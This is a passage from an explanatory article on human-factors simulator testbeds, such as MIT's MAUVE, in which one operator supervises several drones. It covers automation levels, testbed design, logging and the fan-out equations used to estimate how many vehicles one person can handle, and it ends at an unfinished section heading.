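# Simulator testbeds for studying one operator who supervises several uninhabited aircraft

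## What a multi-drone supervision testbed is

A multi-drone supervision testbed is a computer simulation in which one person at a control station oversees several uninhabited aircraft that fly themselves most of the time and occasionally need help. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, build these testbeds for experiments. They script the events of a session in advance, and the software logs what the operator and the aircraft do. Much of the work dates from the 2000s and was aimed at military drones, but one person also divides attention among machines that mostly run on their own in air traffic control and, more recently, in the supervision of AI agents.

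### A few minutes of a session

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes in detail an example from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The operator supervises four drones that have orders to destroy a list of ground targets, each within a fixed time window. The simulation runs about four times faster than real time, so a strike that would take hours fits into a 30-minute session. One of two screens shows a map with the drones, their routes and the targets. The other shows each drone's status and schedule, along with two message windows, one for people and one for the aircraft.

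Suppose an operator is supervising four drones, all following the routes they had at launch. A striped yellow circle appears on the map across the path of drone 2, marking a new threat area where enemy fire will hit the drone every ten seconds while it is inside. The operator selects drone 2, adds a waypoint and drags the route around the circle. Meanwhile, drone 4 reaches its target and begins to circle over it. She can arm its weapon during a ten-second window and must fire within the twenty seconds that follow. Arming and firing take three to seven seconds each, which leaves her between 16 and 24 seconds to spare. Then a superior asks by chat how many targets are due in the next five minutes. If she stops to count them and the window closes, she has missed the target, and drone 4 will keep circling until she sends it somewhere else.

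The experimenters set most of this beforehand, including the starting routes, the targets and their times, and the unexpected events. These events include new threat areas, new targets, targets reassigned from one drone to another, late changes to the orders for checking bomb damage, and a system failure that forces a drone to return to base. The quieter version of the session has 7 of these events and the busier one has 13. Twelve questions also arrive by chat, about one every two minutes.

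A few outcomes depend on chance. For example, an operator who expects a drone to arrive late can ask for a later strike time, and the software approves the request with probability 1 − e^(−t/450), where t is the number of seconds left before the deadline. A request made one minute ahead succeeds about 12 percent of the time, and one made fifteen minutes ahead about 86 percent of the time. Participants know that earlier requests are more likely to be approved, but they do not know the formula.

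The operator controls the waypoints, the order of the targets and which drone goes to each target. She can also recall a drone and, in most versions, she arms and fires the weapons herself. She does not steer the drones or directly control their speed and altitude, though the status window shows both.

The software records every mouse click and message, each drone's position every ten seconds, and the time of each change in a drone's status. It also takes a screenshot about every two minutes. From this record and an observer's notes, researchers can work out when drone 4 began circling needlessly, what the operator was doing then, and when she came back to it. They have to infer what she was attending to, however. Mitchell and colleagues assumed it was whichever drone she had selected, but researchers can't confirm that from a click log.

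### Supervisory control and its nested loops

The operator's job in such a session is supervisory control, which means setting goals for automated vehicles, monitoring them and intervening when needed, instead of steering them. Thomas Sheridan, the engineer whose account most of these researchers use, describes a repeating cycle of five functions in which the human plans a task, instructs the computer, monitors what it does, intervenes when the plan is complete or something goes wrong, and learns from the result. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, adds that the need to monitor and intervene depends on how good the planning and instruction were. In the MIT testbed the first plan is complete before the drones take off, so the experiment is mainly about monitoring, intervening and changing the plan under time pressure.

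Because supervision does not require constant attention, one person can in principle supervise several processes at once. An air traffic controller can handle many aircraft because the pilots do the flying. With drones, something else has to do the flying. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues, 2007) explains what that involves by describing drone control as three nested loops.

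The innermost loop is motion control, which keeps the aircraft flying stably. The next loop is navigation, which covers reaching waypoints, arriving on time and avoiding threat areas. The outermost loop is mission and payload management, which covers deciding which targets matter and how to use the sensors and weapons. A separate loop monitors the health of the aircraft, and a busy operator attends to it only now and then. The outer loops depend on the inner ones. A new waypoint for drone 2 is useless unless the aircraft can hold a stable course towards it. An operator who has to fly by hand has little attention left for the route and the mission. Cummings and colleagues link numerous crashes of the Predator, a large US military drone, to operators who attended to the wrong loop.

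Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, conclude that motion control must be fully automatic before one person can supervise several aircraft. Cummings and colleagues compared nine experimental set-ups from the literature, one of them in air traffic control, and found that all nine automated this inner loop, although none of the original publications discussed the choice. This is more a convention than a test of the rule. Experiments by Wickens and colleagues, which Cummings and Mitchell cite, provide some direct support by showing that automating the inner loop lowered operators' workload and freed them for other tasks.

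Navigation also needs at least partial automation, and more of it as the number of aircraft grows, because an operator busy with local course changes cannot keep up with the mission. In the session above, the drones follow their waypoints on their own, and the operator changes a route only when the situation changes. The human still handles most of the mission loop, often with help from software. Cummings and colleagues wrote in 2007 that automation could not, in general, supply the judgement and abstract reasoning this loop requires. The experiments use this division of work, whether or not that claim still holds.

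### Terms for describing a session

**Level of automation** means how much of a decision or action the machine takes over. Researchers commonly use a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978.

| Level | Division of a decision between human and computer |
|---|---|
| 1 | The human decides and acts without help |
| 2 | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
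| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | The computer carries out its suggestion unless the human vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the human as necessary |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the human only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts and determines whether to inform the human |
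| 10 | The computer decides and acts alone |

When a drone reaches its target, an operator at automation level 1 has to arm and fire by hand. At level 5, which researchers call management by consent, the software proposes to fire and does so only if she agrees. At level 6, called management by exception, the software fires on schedule unless she stops it, and the MIT testbed gives her up to 30 seconds' notice.

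Each control loop can have its own level of automation, so a single level seldom describes the whole system. Cummings and Mitchell criticise two earlier experiments by Ruff and colleagues for assigning one level to all the loops, which makes it hard to tell which loop's automation relieved the operator. In their own experiment, they held the automation of motion control and navigation constant and varied only the automated help with the mission.

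**Task load** is the set of demands that the scenario imposes, and the experimenter chooses it. Seven surprises in half an hour average about one every four minutes, and thirteen average about one every two minutes and twenty seconds. Task load also depends on timing, which these averages don't show. In the busier version, two or three surprises sometimes fall within the same minute, and a new threat area for drone 2 demands more of the operator when drone 4 is waiting to fire.

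**Workload** is the effort a particular operator needs to meet those demands. Researchers estimate it from the operator's ratings, her performance or bodily signals such as heart rate. The superior's question also helps measure workload, since a slow reply suggests that the operator had little capacity to spare. The same task load can produce different workloads. Sibley, Coyne and Morrison (2014), in *Research Considerations for Managing Future Unmanned Systems*, report an earlier experiment with a simulated drone task in which trainees' pupils, which widen with mental effort, became smaller as their performance improved. Practice had presumably reduced the effort the task required.

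**Situation awareness** has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An operator may see that drone 4 is circling, understand that it is circling because its target is no longer on the list, and foresee that it will be late for the next one. She may also reach only the first or second level. Half of the twelve chat questions in the MIT testbed concern the present situation, and the other half require a projection, such as which drones will reach their next waypoint by a given time. Cummings and Mitchell doubted that questions alone were always a valid measure, so they also counted the weapons that operators released on wrong targets. An operator who fires on a target that headquarters cancelled by chat has not taken in the change, even if she answers the questions well.

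**Utilisation** is the share of a session in which the operator is busy with a task. If she spends 12 of the 30 minutes changing routes, firing and answering messages, her utilisation is 40 percent. Sibley and colleagues cite a definition by Cummings and Nehme in which monitoring does not count as busy time, because it involves no interaction with the system. This makes utilisation easy to compute from a log, but an operator concentrating fully on watching four drones can look idle. Mitchell and colleagues cite older research that puts the ceiling for time spent interacting with the system at about 70 percent.

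### Where the research came from

The experiments began with a staffing problem. Sibley and colleagues describe the usual military crew for a single drone as three people: a mission commander, who manages the mission and talks to the people who want its results; an air vehicle operator, who looks after the aircraft's route and condition; and a payload operator, who works the sensors. Mitchell and colleagues also give the Predator a crew of three, plus a support staff many times larger, whereas Cummings and colleagues put the crew at two. By either count, each drone needed more than one person, while the US military's stock of drones grew more than fortyfold between 2002 and 2010.

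Much of that labour went unused. When a drone circles over an area for hours, the air vehicle operator may have nothing to do while the payload operator moves the camera from one object to the next. US defence planners wanted one person to supervise several aircraft instead, and the Pentagon's 2005 roadmap for uninhabited aircraft called for research into the conditions under which a single pilot might do so. Allied countries took up the idea. Draper and van Breda's *Introduction* to a NATO task group's report lists 15 technology demonstrations in eight countries, many of them trials with real vehicles.

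### What the experiments ask, and why they use simulators

Inverting the ratio, so that one operator supervises several vehicles, raises the question of how many vehicles one person can handle. Researchers call this number fan-out. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell observed that the mental limits on fan-out were poorly understood, and argued that any estimate has to include the time vehicles spend waiting for the operator.

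Researchers also want to know where the operator's attention goes. A person who could manage four drones one after another may still lose track of one when several need attention at once. In the MIT scheduling experiment, Cummings and Mitchell saw an overloaded operator leave a drone circling over a target for nearly five minutes before realising that it had stopped carrying out its plan.

A case for smaller crews also has to deal with failures as well as routine flight. Mitchell and colleagues recount the loss of a Predator in Bosnia in 1999, when ice formed on the aircraft and the extra work delayed the crew's response for too long, even though the crew had only one aircraft to look after. According to Sibley and colleagues, worry about emergencies is one of the main reasons the military assigns as many people to quiet missions as to demanding ones.

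A simulator suits all of these questions because the experimenter can repeat the same events. The threat area appears on drone 2's route at the same moment for every participant, so if one group copes better, the reason is more likely to be the display or the automation than chance differences in events. Participants' decisions can still change what they face. For example, a participant who has already sent drone 2 elsewhere never meets the threat.

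Failures in a simulator also harm nobody. Across their sessions, Cummings and Mitchell's twelve participants destroyed eight targets that they had orders to spare, so no one could run that experiment with live weapons. When Sibley and colleagues wrote, the US military did not yet have the systems in question or a settled idea of what their operators would do, so researchers could study the job only by simulating it.

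These testbeds sacrifice some realism. Sibley and colleagues note that designers keep the tasks simple enough for untrained volunteers to learn quickly, and that most experiments hold people at a high and steady pace, often six or seven tasks a minute. This yields plenty of data but resembles only a narrow range of real missions, because many real missions include long stretches when the operator has little to do but watch.

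## Choosing or building the simulator

MAUVE (Multi-Aerial Unmanned Vehicle Experiment), the MIT testbed with four strike drones, has the six parts that any such testbed needs: a vehicle model, an event script, a payload task (the work with sensors or weapons), a secondary task, a decision aid and a time-stamped log. A research group can borrow these parts or write its own, but each part involves choices that affect the results.

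### The parts of a testbed

The vehicle model determines how the aircraft move and what they do without orders. MAUVE's model can be simple because the operator never controls speed or altitude. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) lists six actions for each drone: flying to a target, circling, arming, firing, checking bomb damage and returning to base. A drone that misses its firing window keeps circling until the operator sends it on, and this rule strongly affects the results. It makes neglect easy to see in the data, but it also lengthens the delays that neglect causes. If the drones moved on by themselves after a missed target, the same operators would leave them waiting for less time and might seem able to supervise more of them.

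More physical detail doesn't necessarily help. In *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, Lim, Choi and Yang (2019) gave their six simulated drones a detailed flight model of an aircraft with a four-metre wingspan, including its engine and landing gear. But participants only had to look for a target in a photograph and click one of two buttons before the drone left the area. That task depends on when each drone arrives and hardly at all on its aerodynamics.

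MAUVE's map screen colours each drone by its current action, for example blue in flight, orange while circling and red while firing. A diamond marks each target and shows its priority. The schedule screen shows when each drone should reach its targets and includes the decision aid, which comes in four versions. The simplest is a table of times. The other three use a timeline of the next fifteen minutes, and two of them add further help from the software. On the timeline, a drone needs attention if its colour differs from that of its current block. With the table, the operator has to compare numbers to find the same problem, so the choice of display affects how quickly she notices a drone that needs help.

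Two further screens show the colour key and a ranked list of objectives, with getting the drones back to base on time first and answering chat messages last. Researchers need this ranking to tell whether an operator who ignored a question to save a target made a mistake or a sensible choice.

The event script fixes what happens and when. MAUVE has 19 targets, and if nothing unexpected happens, each drone arrives 30 seconds before it may arm its weapon. The experimenters kept this margin the same in the quiet and busy sessions so that the number of surprises was the only important difference. Because each participant flew both sessions, the experimenters mirrored and rotated the routes and renamed the targets so that participants would not recognise the first session in the second.

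Experienced people can help to write a script. Hughes, Rothwell and colleagues (2015), in *Supervisory Presentation for Research, Information, Integration and Testing (SPRINT)*, describe a planning exercise in which staff who had evaluated multi-drone technology worked through a convoy-escort scenario while explaining their reasoning aloud. In the scenario, some events rerouted the convoy, and at times the available drones could not meet every demand. The exercise was meant to set requirements for a planning tool, but it can also reveal scripted events that experts find trivial or impossible. A script can still be too easy. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise a US Air Force experiment in which participants reported fairly low workload, which limited how far the results applied. The researchers repeated the study with harder and more frequent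 tasks.

Participants' scores can be hard to compare even when everyone gets the same script, because each person's decisions change what they face later. In SCOUT, a testbed at the US Naval Research Laboratory, operators send three drones to search for targets, and new targets appear at the same moments for everyone. Operators who began with different plans will have their drones in different places by then, so a new target may be a good opportunity for one and useless to another. The laboratory and the University of Connecticut developed a way to calculate the best available plan at each decision point, given where that operator's drones are, so that researchers can compare each decision with the best one open to that operator. A target's value in this calculation is its points multiplied by the share of the search area that a drone can cover before the deadline. For example, a 1,000-point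 target with 55 percent coverage is worth 550 points.

The same calculation may help measure how difficult a decision is. In one example, the scores of the ten best plans had a standard deviation of 127 points when the drones started far apart, and 57 when they started close together with the same targets. The developers suspected that the second problem was harder because more plans looked about equally good, but they had not yet confirmed this. Choosing the wrong plan also affects the score less when the plans are nearly equal, so a harder decision need not produce a worse score.

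The payload task is the job the aircraft is sent to do. In MAUVE, this is mainly arming and firing. The software enables the fire button only when the drone is over the right target, armed and inside the time window. An operator therefore cannot fire too early, but she can still fire on a target that headquarters has removed from the list. Experimenters can count only the errors that the software permits. In many other testbeds, the operator instead has to find or identify something in pictures.

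The secondary task measures the operator's spare capacity. In MAUVE, the operator answers chat questions with numbers that take at most four keystrokes, so that slow typists are not at a disadvantage. However, a question can become harder if she delays answering it. For example, she can read the number of targets due in the next five minutes from the schedule if she replies promptly, but some of those targets may have disappeared from the display by the time she replies late, and she then has to remember them.

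Donmez, Graham and Cummings (2008), in *Assessing the Impact of Haptic Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators*, used MAUVE with a simpler secondary task. Participants listened to recorded radio traffic and clicked a button whenever they heard the word "push", which occurred 62 times in 30 minutes. This task samples spare capacity about five times as often as twelve questions do, but it does not measure situation awareness, because participants can recognise a word without understanding the mission.

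### The main testbeds compared

The table describes typical set-ups. Most of these programs can run other scenarios as well.

| Testbed | Vehicles | Operator's tasks | What researchers can vary | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE (MIT) | Four identical strike drones | Change routes, arm and fire, answer messages | Decision aid, surprises, number of drones | Clicks, messages, positions, changes of status |
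| RESCHU (MIT) | Mixed vehicles, often air and sea | Assign vehicles, avoid hazards, identify objects in pictures | Vehicle types, mission, automation | Response times, damage to vehicles |
| MIIIRO (US Air Force) | Several drones | Check images, approve or change routes | Level of automation | Responses to tasks and to the automation |
| ALOA (US Air Force) | One or several drones | Allocate imaging tasks, plan routes, analyse images | Automation of each task, reliability of the route planner | Time and accuracy on each task |
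| SCOUT (US Navy) | Three drones with different speeds and sensors | Plan searches, answer messages, watch airspace and fuel | Event timing, target values and deadlines | Decisions, replies, eye and heart data |
| University of Illinois simulator | One or two drones | Fly to targets, search the ground, watch for system failures | Autopilot, alerts and their reliability | Flight error, detections, response times |
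| OPS-USERS (MIT) | Small mixed team, including an armed drone | Create search tasks, identify targets, approve plans | How often the planner prompts a new plan | Area searched, targets found and tracked |
| IMPACT (US Air Force) | About a dozen air, ground and surface vehicles | Defend a base by choosing prepared tactics | Form of automation, pace of events | Actions at the interface, task results |
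| HARIS (UK universities) | A swarm | Set goals, monitor, overrule the swarm | Degree of human control | Progress on search or delivery tasks |

MIT built RESCHU, the Research Environment for Supervisory Control of Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicles, to run online, and it has long been used outside the laboratory that wrote it. Its vehicles have different jobs, such as wide-area sensing, close surveillance and collecting images. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a US Navy variant called RESCHU SP, in which one operator defends an oil platform. The operator sends a surface vessel to an unknown contact, judges from a picture whether the contact is friend or foe, and assigns an underwater vehicle to attack it if it is an enemy. The aircraft fly set patterns, which the operator changes when a hazard appears.

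Lim and colleagues list several other versions of RESCHU. The Naval Postgraduate School made a tablet version, which went into F-18 training simulators, and another version with three modes: the software assigns the missions, the operator rearranges the software's assignments, or the operator makes all the assignments. At the Naval Research Laboratory, operators used RESCHU to guide five drones carrying cargo past danger areas. Reusing the simulator saves programming, but comparing results across RESCHU studies requires care. An operator may be identifying ships in one study and delivering cargo in another, and there is no reason to expect the same fan-out from both.

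The US Air Force began with MIIIRO, a station with two monitors, a keyboard and a mouse. Its successor, ALOA (Adaptive Levels of Autonomy), came from the company OR Concepts Applied. In ALOA, new image requests arrive during the mission, and the operator divides them among the drones and then changes the routes to match. Researchers can set the level of automation separately for these two steps, so they don't have to describe the whole system with one label. According to Ruff and Calhoun, the first ALOA experiment, which compared one vehicle with three, also served as a check that the simulator worked properly.

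SCOUT, the Supervisory Control Operations User Testbed, puts more weight on planning. Participants have up to ten minutes to plan before the mission starts. They earn points for finding targets and for giving headquarters timely and accurate information, and lose points for entering restricted airspace. The laboratory fitted the station with eye trackers and a heart monitor to record eye movements and heart activity as well as clicks.

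The University of Illinois simulator is closer to piloting. Without its autopilot, the participant has to fly as well as search the ground and watch the gauges, so it is useful for measuring how much automating the inner control loops reduces the operator's work. OPS-USERS and IMPACT are further from piloting. In OPS-USERS, the vehicles divide the work among themselves and the operator influences the plan. In IMPACT, the operator calls a "play", a prepared tactic such as searching along a road, and software chooses which vehicles will carry it out and how. HARIS, the Human And Robot Interactive Swarm simulator, extends this to swarms and lets several people take part at once. For these systems, the number of vehicles is a poor guide to the operator's task load, since one command can move many of them.

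Obtaining a testbed can be harder than choosing one. Other laboratories have obtained RESCHU's source code, but anyone who wants MAUVE, MIIIRO, ALOA, SCOUT or the Illinois simulator should ask its developers for a working copy before planning a study. These five programs are from ten to more than twenty years old, and MAUVE ran on a special four-screen workstation, so a copy may not run on a current computer. Anyone who wants OPS-USERS, IMPACT or HARIS should also start by asking the developers.

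Researchers can also start with open-source software. ACTIVE Laboratory's *MIX* is a free testbed with separate programs for the operator's station and the simulated vehicles. It can add tasks such as radio communication and map updates, and its common message format lets real vehicles join. Other groups adapt software written for real drones. Lim and colleagues modified MissionPlanner, an open-source ground control program. LSTS's *Neptus* supports planning, simulation, execution and post-mission analysis for vehicles in the air and at sea. The Air Force Research Laboratory has Vigilant Spirit, a control station designed for multi-drone research, and Fusion, a software framework which Hughes and colleagues say IMPACT is built on.

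Control software of this kind provides a map and vehicles, but researchers must still add the event script, the secondary task and much of the logging. For a study that needs only simple drones and a few kinds of event, writing a small simulator may take less work than adapting a large one.

### Identical or mixed vehicles, independent or cooperating

Identical vehicles make the mathematics easier. If every drone does the same job, researchers can pool all the requests for help and use an average interaction time. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to understand one vehicle's problem, solve it and issue the command. Crandall and Cummings (2007) believed that their theory also applied to mixed teams, but that these teams raised additional issues.

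Suppose, for example, that a camera drone needs 10 seconds of help at a time and a strike drone needs 50. If both need help equally often, the average is 30 seconds, which describes neither drone. An operator might manage six camera drones comfortably but fail with three strike drones. A mixed team also adds the work of choosing a vehicle. In SCOUT, the operator may have to choose between a slow drone near the target and a faster one that is farther away but has a better sensor. Nehme's MIT doctoral thesis, *Modeling human supervisory control in heterogeneous unmanned vehicle systems* (2009), is about teams of this kind.

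Cooperation between vehicles changes the results too. MAUVE's drones are largely independent, so a detour for drone 2 delays drone 4 only if it keeps the operator from attending to drone 4. In RESCHU SP, the underwater vehicle cannot attack until a surface vessel has identified the enemy, so if the operator overlooks the surface vessel for 40 seconds, the attack starts 40 seconds late. A researcher who adds up the delays of individual vehicles counts the same lapse twice. Mobility Engineering Technology describes this arrangement as a network of queues, in which tasks pass between the operator, the software and the vehicles and sometimes return to an earlier stage.

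Identical, independent vehicles are a good choice for a first test of a formula, but results from them are a poor basis for staffing a mixed team. To predict how a mixed team will perform, researchers need to simulate its actual vehicle types and dependencies.

### Time compression

Running the simulation faster than real time produces more events per hour of a participant's time. At MAUVE's fourfold speed, however, the operator still reads, thinks and clicks at her normal pace while the drones move faster, which changes the ratio the experiment is meant to measure.

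For example, suppose a real drone flies for 20 minutes between problems and each problem takes the operator 30 seconds to fix. The drone occupies her for 30 seconds in every 1,230, or about 2.4 percent of her time. With fourfold compression, the 20 minutes shrink to five, but the fix still takes 30 seconds. The drone now occupies her for 30 seconds in every 330, or about 9 percent. Because each drone takes up nearly four times as much of her time, a fan-out estimate from the compressed session would be much too low for the original mission, although it might suit a real mission that is four times as eventful.

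Compression also removes the quiet periods. Sibley, Coyne and Sherwood, in *Research Considerations and Tools for Evaluating Human-Automation Interaction with Future Unmanned Systems*, point out that such a busy pace conflicts with the usual purpose of automation, which is to make interaction less frequent. A fast session can show how an operator handles several problems close together, but testing whether she would still be alert after an uneventful hour requires at least some sessions in real time.

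Researchers should report how much the simulator compresses time and which durations this affects. In MAUVE, the compression applies to flight, but a reply to a request for a later strike always takes five seconds of session time, and the arming window lasts ten seconds. Another laboratory that slowed the flights to real time would have to decide whether to lengthen these intervals too.

### Laboratory or online participants

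Participants need a lot of training to use MAUVE. In the 2005 experiment, they trained for 90 to 120 minutes and then had to complete a 15-minute practice mission with no more than two planning or targeting mistakes. Two of the twelve needed extra practice. Each person then provided one hour of data. The experiment compared four versions of the decision aid, so only three people used each one. Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge that the small sample limits how far the results generalise.

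An online testbed such as RESCHU can reach many more people, which helps when individual differences are large. It also suits missions that participants can learn quickly. But researchers lose control over screen size, noise and interruptions. A participant who leaves a drone circling for two minutes may have lost track of it, or may have gone to answer the door. In the laboratory, an observer can note which happened. Online software can record when the participant switches to another window, but not when she looks away from the computer.

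Running a study in a laboratory does not guarantee careful procedure. In the study by Donmez and colleagues, most of the thirteen participants were members of the MIT laboratory that had built MAUVE, so they may not be typical users. The researchers also had to discard one participant's data because the experimenter had not trained that person properly. An automatic tutorial that ends with a test would help prevent that mistake, whether the study takes place in a laboratory or outside it.

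A reasonable compromise is to test displays and event scripts online, then bring a smaller group into the laboratory for long missions, eye tracking or difficult training. Both groups should fly at least one identical session so that researchers can see whether the setting changes performance.

### What the log has to contain

The log should contain the vehicles' problems as well as the operator's actions. Suppose that drone 2 flies into a threat area and the software writes these entries:

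| Session time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Drone 2 enters the threat area |
| 10:50 | Operator selects drone 2 |
| 11:10 | Operator sends a new route |
| 11:16 | Drone 2 leaves the threat area |

The drone waited 50 seconds for attention. The operator then needed 20 seconds to find and send a solution, and the drone took six more seconds to fly clear. If the software had logged only the operator's clicks, it would not have recorded when the drone began to need help. Researchers could still calculate the 20 seconds of interaction time, but not the wait time, which is the time a vehicle that needs help spends without it. They could not tell whether an operator had noticed the danger at once or overlooked it for three minutes, and they could not include waiting in an estimate of fan-out.

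MAUVE avoids this gap because a drone sends a message when it comes under fire, and the software saves the messages. A video of the screen is a useful backup. Donmez and colleagues recorded both displays throughout, so someone could find an event later by hand.

The moment a problem starts is harder to define when the problem develops gradually. In the version of MAUVE that Donmez and colleagues used, crosswinds push the drones off course, and all of them drift back and forth slightly even when nothing is wrong. The researchers told participants to respond once a drone no longer touched the line that marked its route. A stricter limit would give an earlier start and therefore a longer wait before the operator responds. The software should store each drone's actual position and planned route several times a minute, so that researchers can recalculate the wait with a different limit.

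The log also has to show what the operator was doing during those 50 seconds. If she was changing drone 4's route, drone 2 had to wait until she finished, but if she was doing nothing, she had probably not noticed that drone 2 needed her. Telling these cases apart requires timing all clicks, messages and vehicle states by the same clock. Eye trackers and heart monitors need that clock too, since an error of a few seconds could connect a glance with the wrong event. For a decision aid, the log should include each recommendation, whether it was correct and whether the operator followed it. It should also include chance outcomes, such as a refused request for more time.

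Some measures cannot be obtained even from a complete log. Cummings and Mitchell wanted to measure how long operators took to reorient themselves after switching from one drone to another. Their software tracked the cursor and the controls, which showed when an operator was working on a drone, but not when she had finished recalling its situation and started solving the problem, because nothing visible happens at that moment. They suggested that physiological measures or a more carefully designed scenario might separate recall from problem solving.

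The best protection against losing data is to run a complete practice session and calculate every planned measure from its log before recruiting anyone. Donmez and colleagues lost the first participant's data for one of their two conditions because of a software bug, which they later fixed.

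## Estimating how many vehicles one person can handle: the fan-out equation

The simplest estimate of fan-out compares how long a vehicle can work alone with how long the operator takes to help it. If a drone flies for several minutes between problems and each problem takes the operator half a minute, she can spend the rest of the time on other drones. Researchers at Brigham Young University in Utah turned this idea into an equation in 2003 and 2004, using simulated ground robots, and drone researchers still use it. The equation has two forms, and their estimates can differ by as much as one vehicle.

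### Deriving the two forms

One form starts from neglect time, which is how long the operator can ignore a vehicle before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Suppose that each drone has a neglect time of 120 seconds and an interaction time of 30 seconds. When the operator finishes with drone 1, she has 120 seconds before she must return to it, which is enough for four interactions with other drones. Including drone 1, she can handle five:

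fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5

With five drones, she gets back to drone 1 just as its 120 seconds run out. With six, she gets back to each drone 30 seconds late.

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) derived this result from robot attention demand, the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up. Each drone in the example takes 30 of every 150 seconds, or 20 percent, so five drones take all of the operator's time. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) described fan-out as one plus the ratio of neglect time to interaction time, and treated it as an upper bound for identical robots that work independently.

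Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, used activity time instead. This is how long a vehicle makes progress after a command, until it stops or gets a new command:

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

Activity time can include moments when the operator is already dealing with the vehicle again. A drone usually keeps flying its old route while she draws a new one. A drone that is circling over a finished target, on the other hand, makes no progress until she sends it on. Olsen and Wood call the fraction of the interaction during which the vehicle is also working the overlap, and they relate the two times as follows:

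activity time = overlap × interaction time + neglect time

Dividing both sides by interaction time gives:

activity time ÷ interaction time = overlap + neglect time ÷ interaction time

If the vehicle works throughout the interaction, the overlap is 1 and the two forms agree. If it stands idle throughout, the overlap is 0 and the activity-time form gives one vehicle fewer. For the drones in the example:

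| Overlap | Activity time | Activity time ÷ interaction time | Neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 s | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 135 s | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0 | 120 s | 4 | 5 |

In the last row, the operator can still look after five drones in turn, but the one she is working on is always idle, so only four are making progress at any moment. The neglect-time form gives the total number of vehicles in her care, while the activity-time form gives only the number at work. Results from two studies may not be directly comparable if the studies used different forms.

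Olsen and Wood illustrate the extremes with a car and a factory robot. A car moves while the driver steers, so its overlap is about 1, but its neglect time is close to zero and one person can drive only one car. A factory robot does nothing during setup, but if it runs for 60 days after one day of setup, one person could keep 60 of them running.

In both forms of the equation, the operator is busy all the time. In the example, five interactions fill the 150 seconds, leaving no time for a chat message. If she should be busy for at most 70 percent of a session, the ceiling Mitchell and colleagues cite, she has 105 seconds in each round and can handle only three drones.

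For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues replace the single number with a test of whether a given team is feasible. Each vehicle's neglect time must be long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. Suppose a team has three camera drones, each with an interaction time of 10 seconds and a neglect time of 60, and one strike drone with an interaction time of 50 seconds and a neglect time of 200. The team fails the test because, while one camera drone waits, the operator needs 10 + 10 + 50 = 70 seconds for the others, 10 seconds more than the waiting drone's neglect time. Putting the team's average times into the fan-out equation gives 5.75, which would suggest that one operator could easily handle all four drones.

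### Neglect tolerance and the acceptable level

A vehicle's performance usually declines gradually after the operator turns away, so its neglect time depends on how much decline the researcher accepts. Olsen and Goodrich picture this as a curve of effectiveness against time since the operator last paid attention. The neglect time is the point where the curve falls to the minimum effectiveness the researcher accepts. Raising that minimum shortens the neglect time and lowers the estimated fan-out, even with the same vehicles and operator.

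Researchers call a vehicle's ability to work without attention its neglect tolerance. Crandall and colleagues define it as the pair of neglect time and interaction time, because a vehicle that works alone for an hour gives the operator little freedom if it then needs an hour of instruction. Neglect tolerance also depends on the surroundings, because a robot that stops at obstacles will stop sooner in a crowded area.

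Longer neglect times are not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. The operator can then handle more robots, but each one searches less ground per minute.

Crandall and colleagues measured neglect tolerance without a large team of robots. Forty students each guided a simulated robot through a maze-like world and clicked a button when they were satisfied with its progress. The software then kept them from returning to that robot for a set period, from 10 to 60 seconds for the most independent type of robot. Meanwhile, they guided a second robot or did two-digit sums. The researchers measured performance as the robot's progress towards its goal divided by the progress it could have made at top speed.

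After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot following a list of waypoints was still performing at about 40 percent of its capacity. The performance of a robot that needed an instruction at each junction, and of one that students drove with a joystick, had fallen to or near zero. If 30 percent were the acceptable level, only the robot with waypoints would have a neglect time longer than 30 seconds.

The researchers then tested whether such curves could predict a team's performance. They measured two types of robot with 13 people and asked another 24 to manage three robots each. In simple worlds, the predicted completion times were close to those observed. In complex worlds, teams made up mostly or entirely of the less autonomous robots finished much sooner than predicted. Their operators had parked robots in different areas and waited for a goal to appear near one of them. This worked because any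 robot could collect any goal, so the robots were not fully independent of one another. The predictions still ranked the teams in almost the right order, which is often enough for choosing between designs.

### Measuring fan-out from a team

Researchers can also estimate fan-out by adding vehicles until the operator's performance stops rising. If an operator finds more targets with six drones than with four, but no more with eight, the fan-out is probably five or six. This method measures the benefit of extra vehicles directly, but it requires many sessions with each number of vehicles. Olsen and Wood considered it too expensive for tasks that last from 20 minutes to several hours.

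Olsen and Wood preferred to give each operator more robots than anyone could use and count the active ones at regular intervals. If the counts are 5, 4, 6 and 5, the fan-out estimate is their average, 5. This method requires testing only one team size. However, the surplus robots may distract the operator, and the count includes robots that are moving to no purpose. They accepted the distraction because they mainly wanted to compare interfaces.

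Later authors have sometimes confused the two procedures. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) credits Olsen and Wood with finding a plateau of about eight robots, after which extra robots brought diminishing returns. Olsen and Wood reported no such measurement. Their graph of a plateau only illustrates the idea, and their experimental fan-out figures are counts of active robots.

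### Why interaction time has to be calculated

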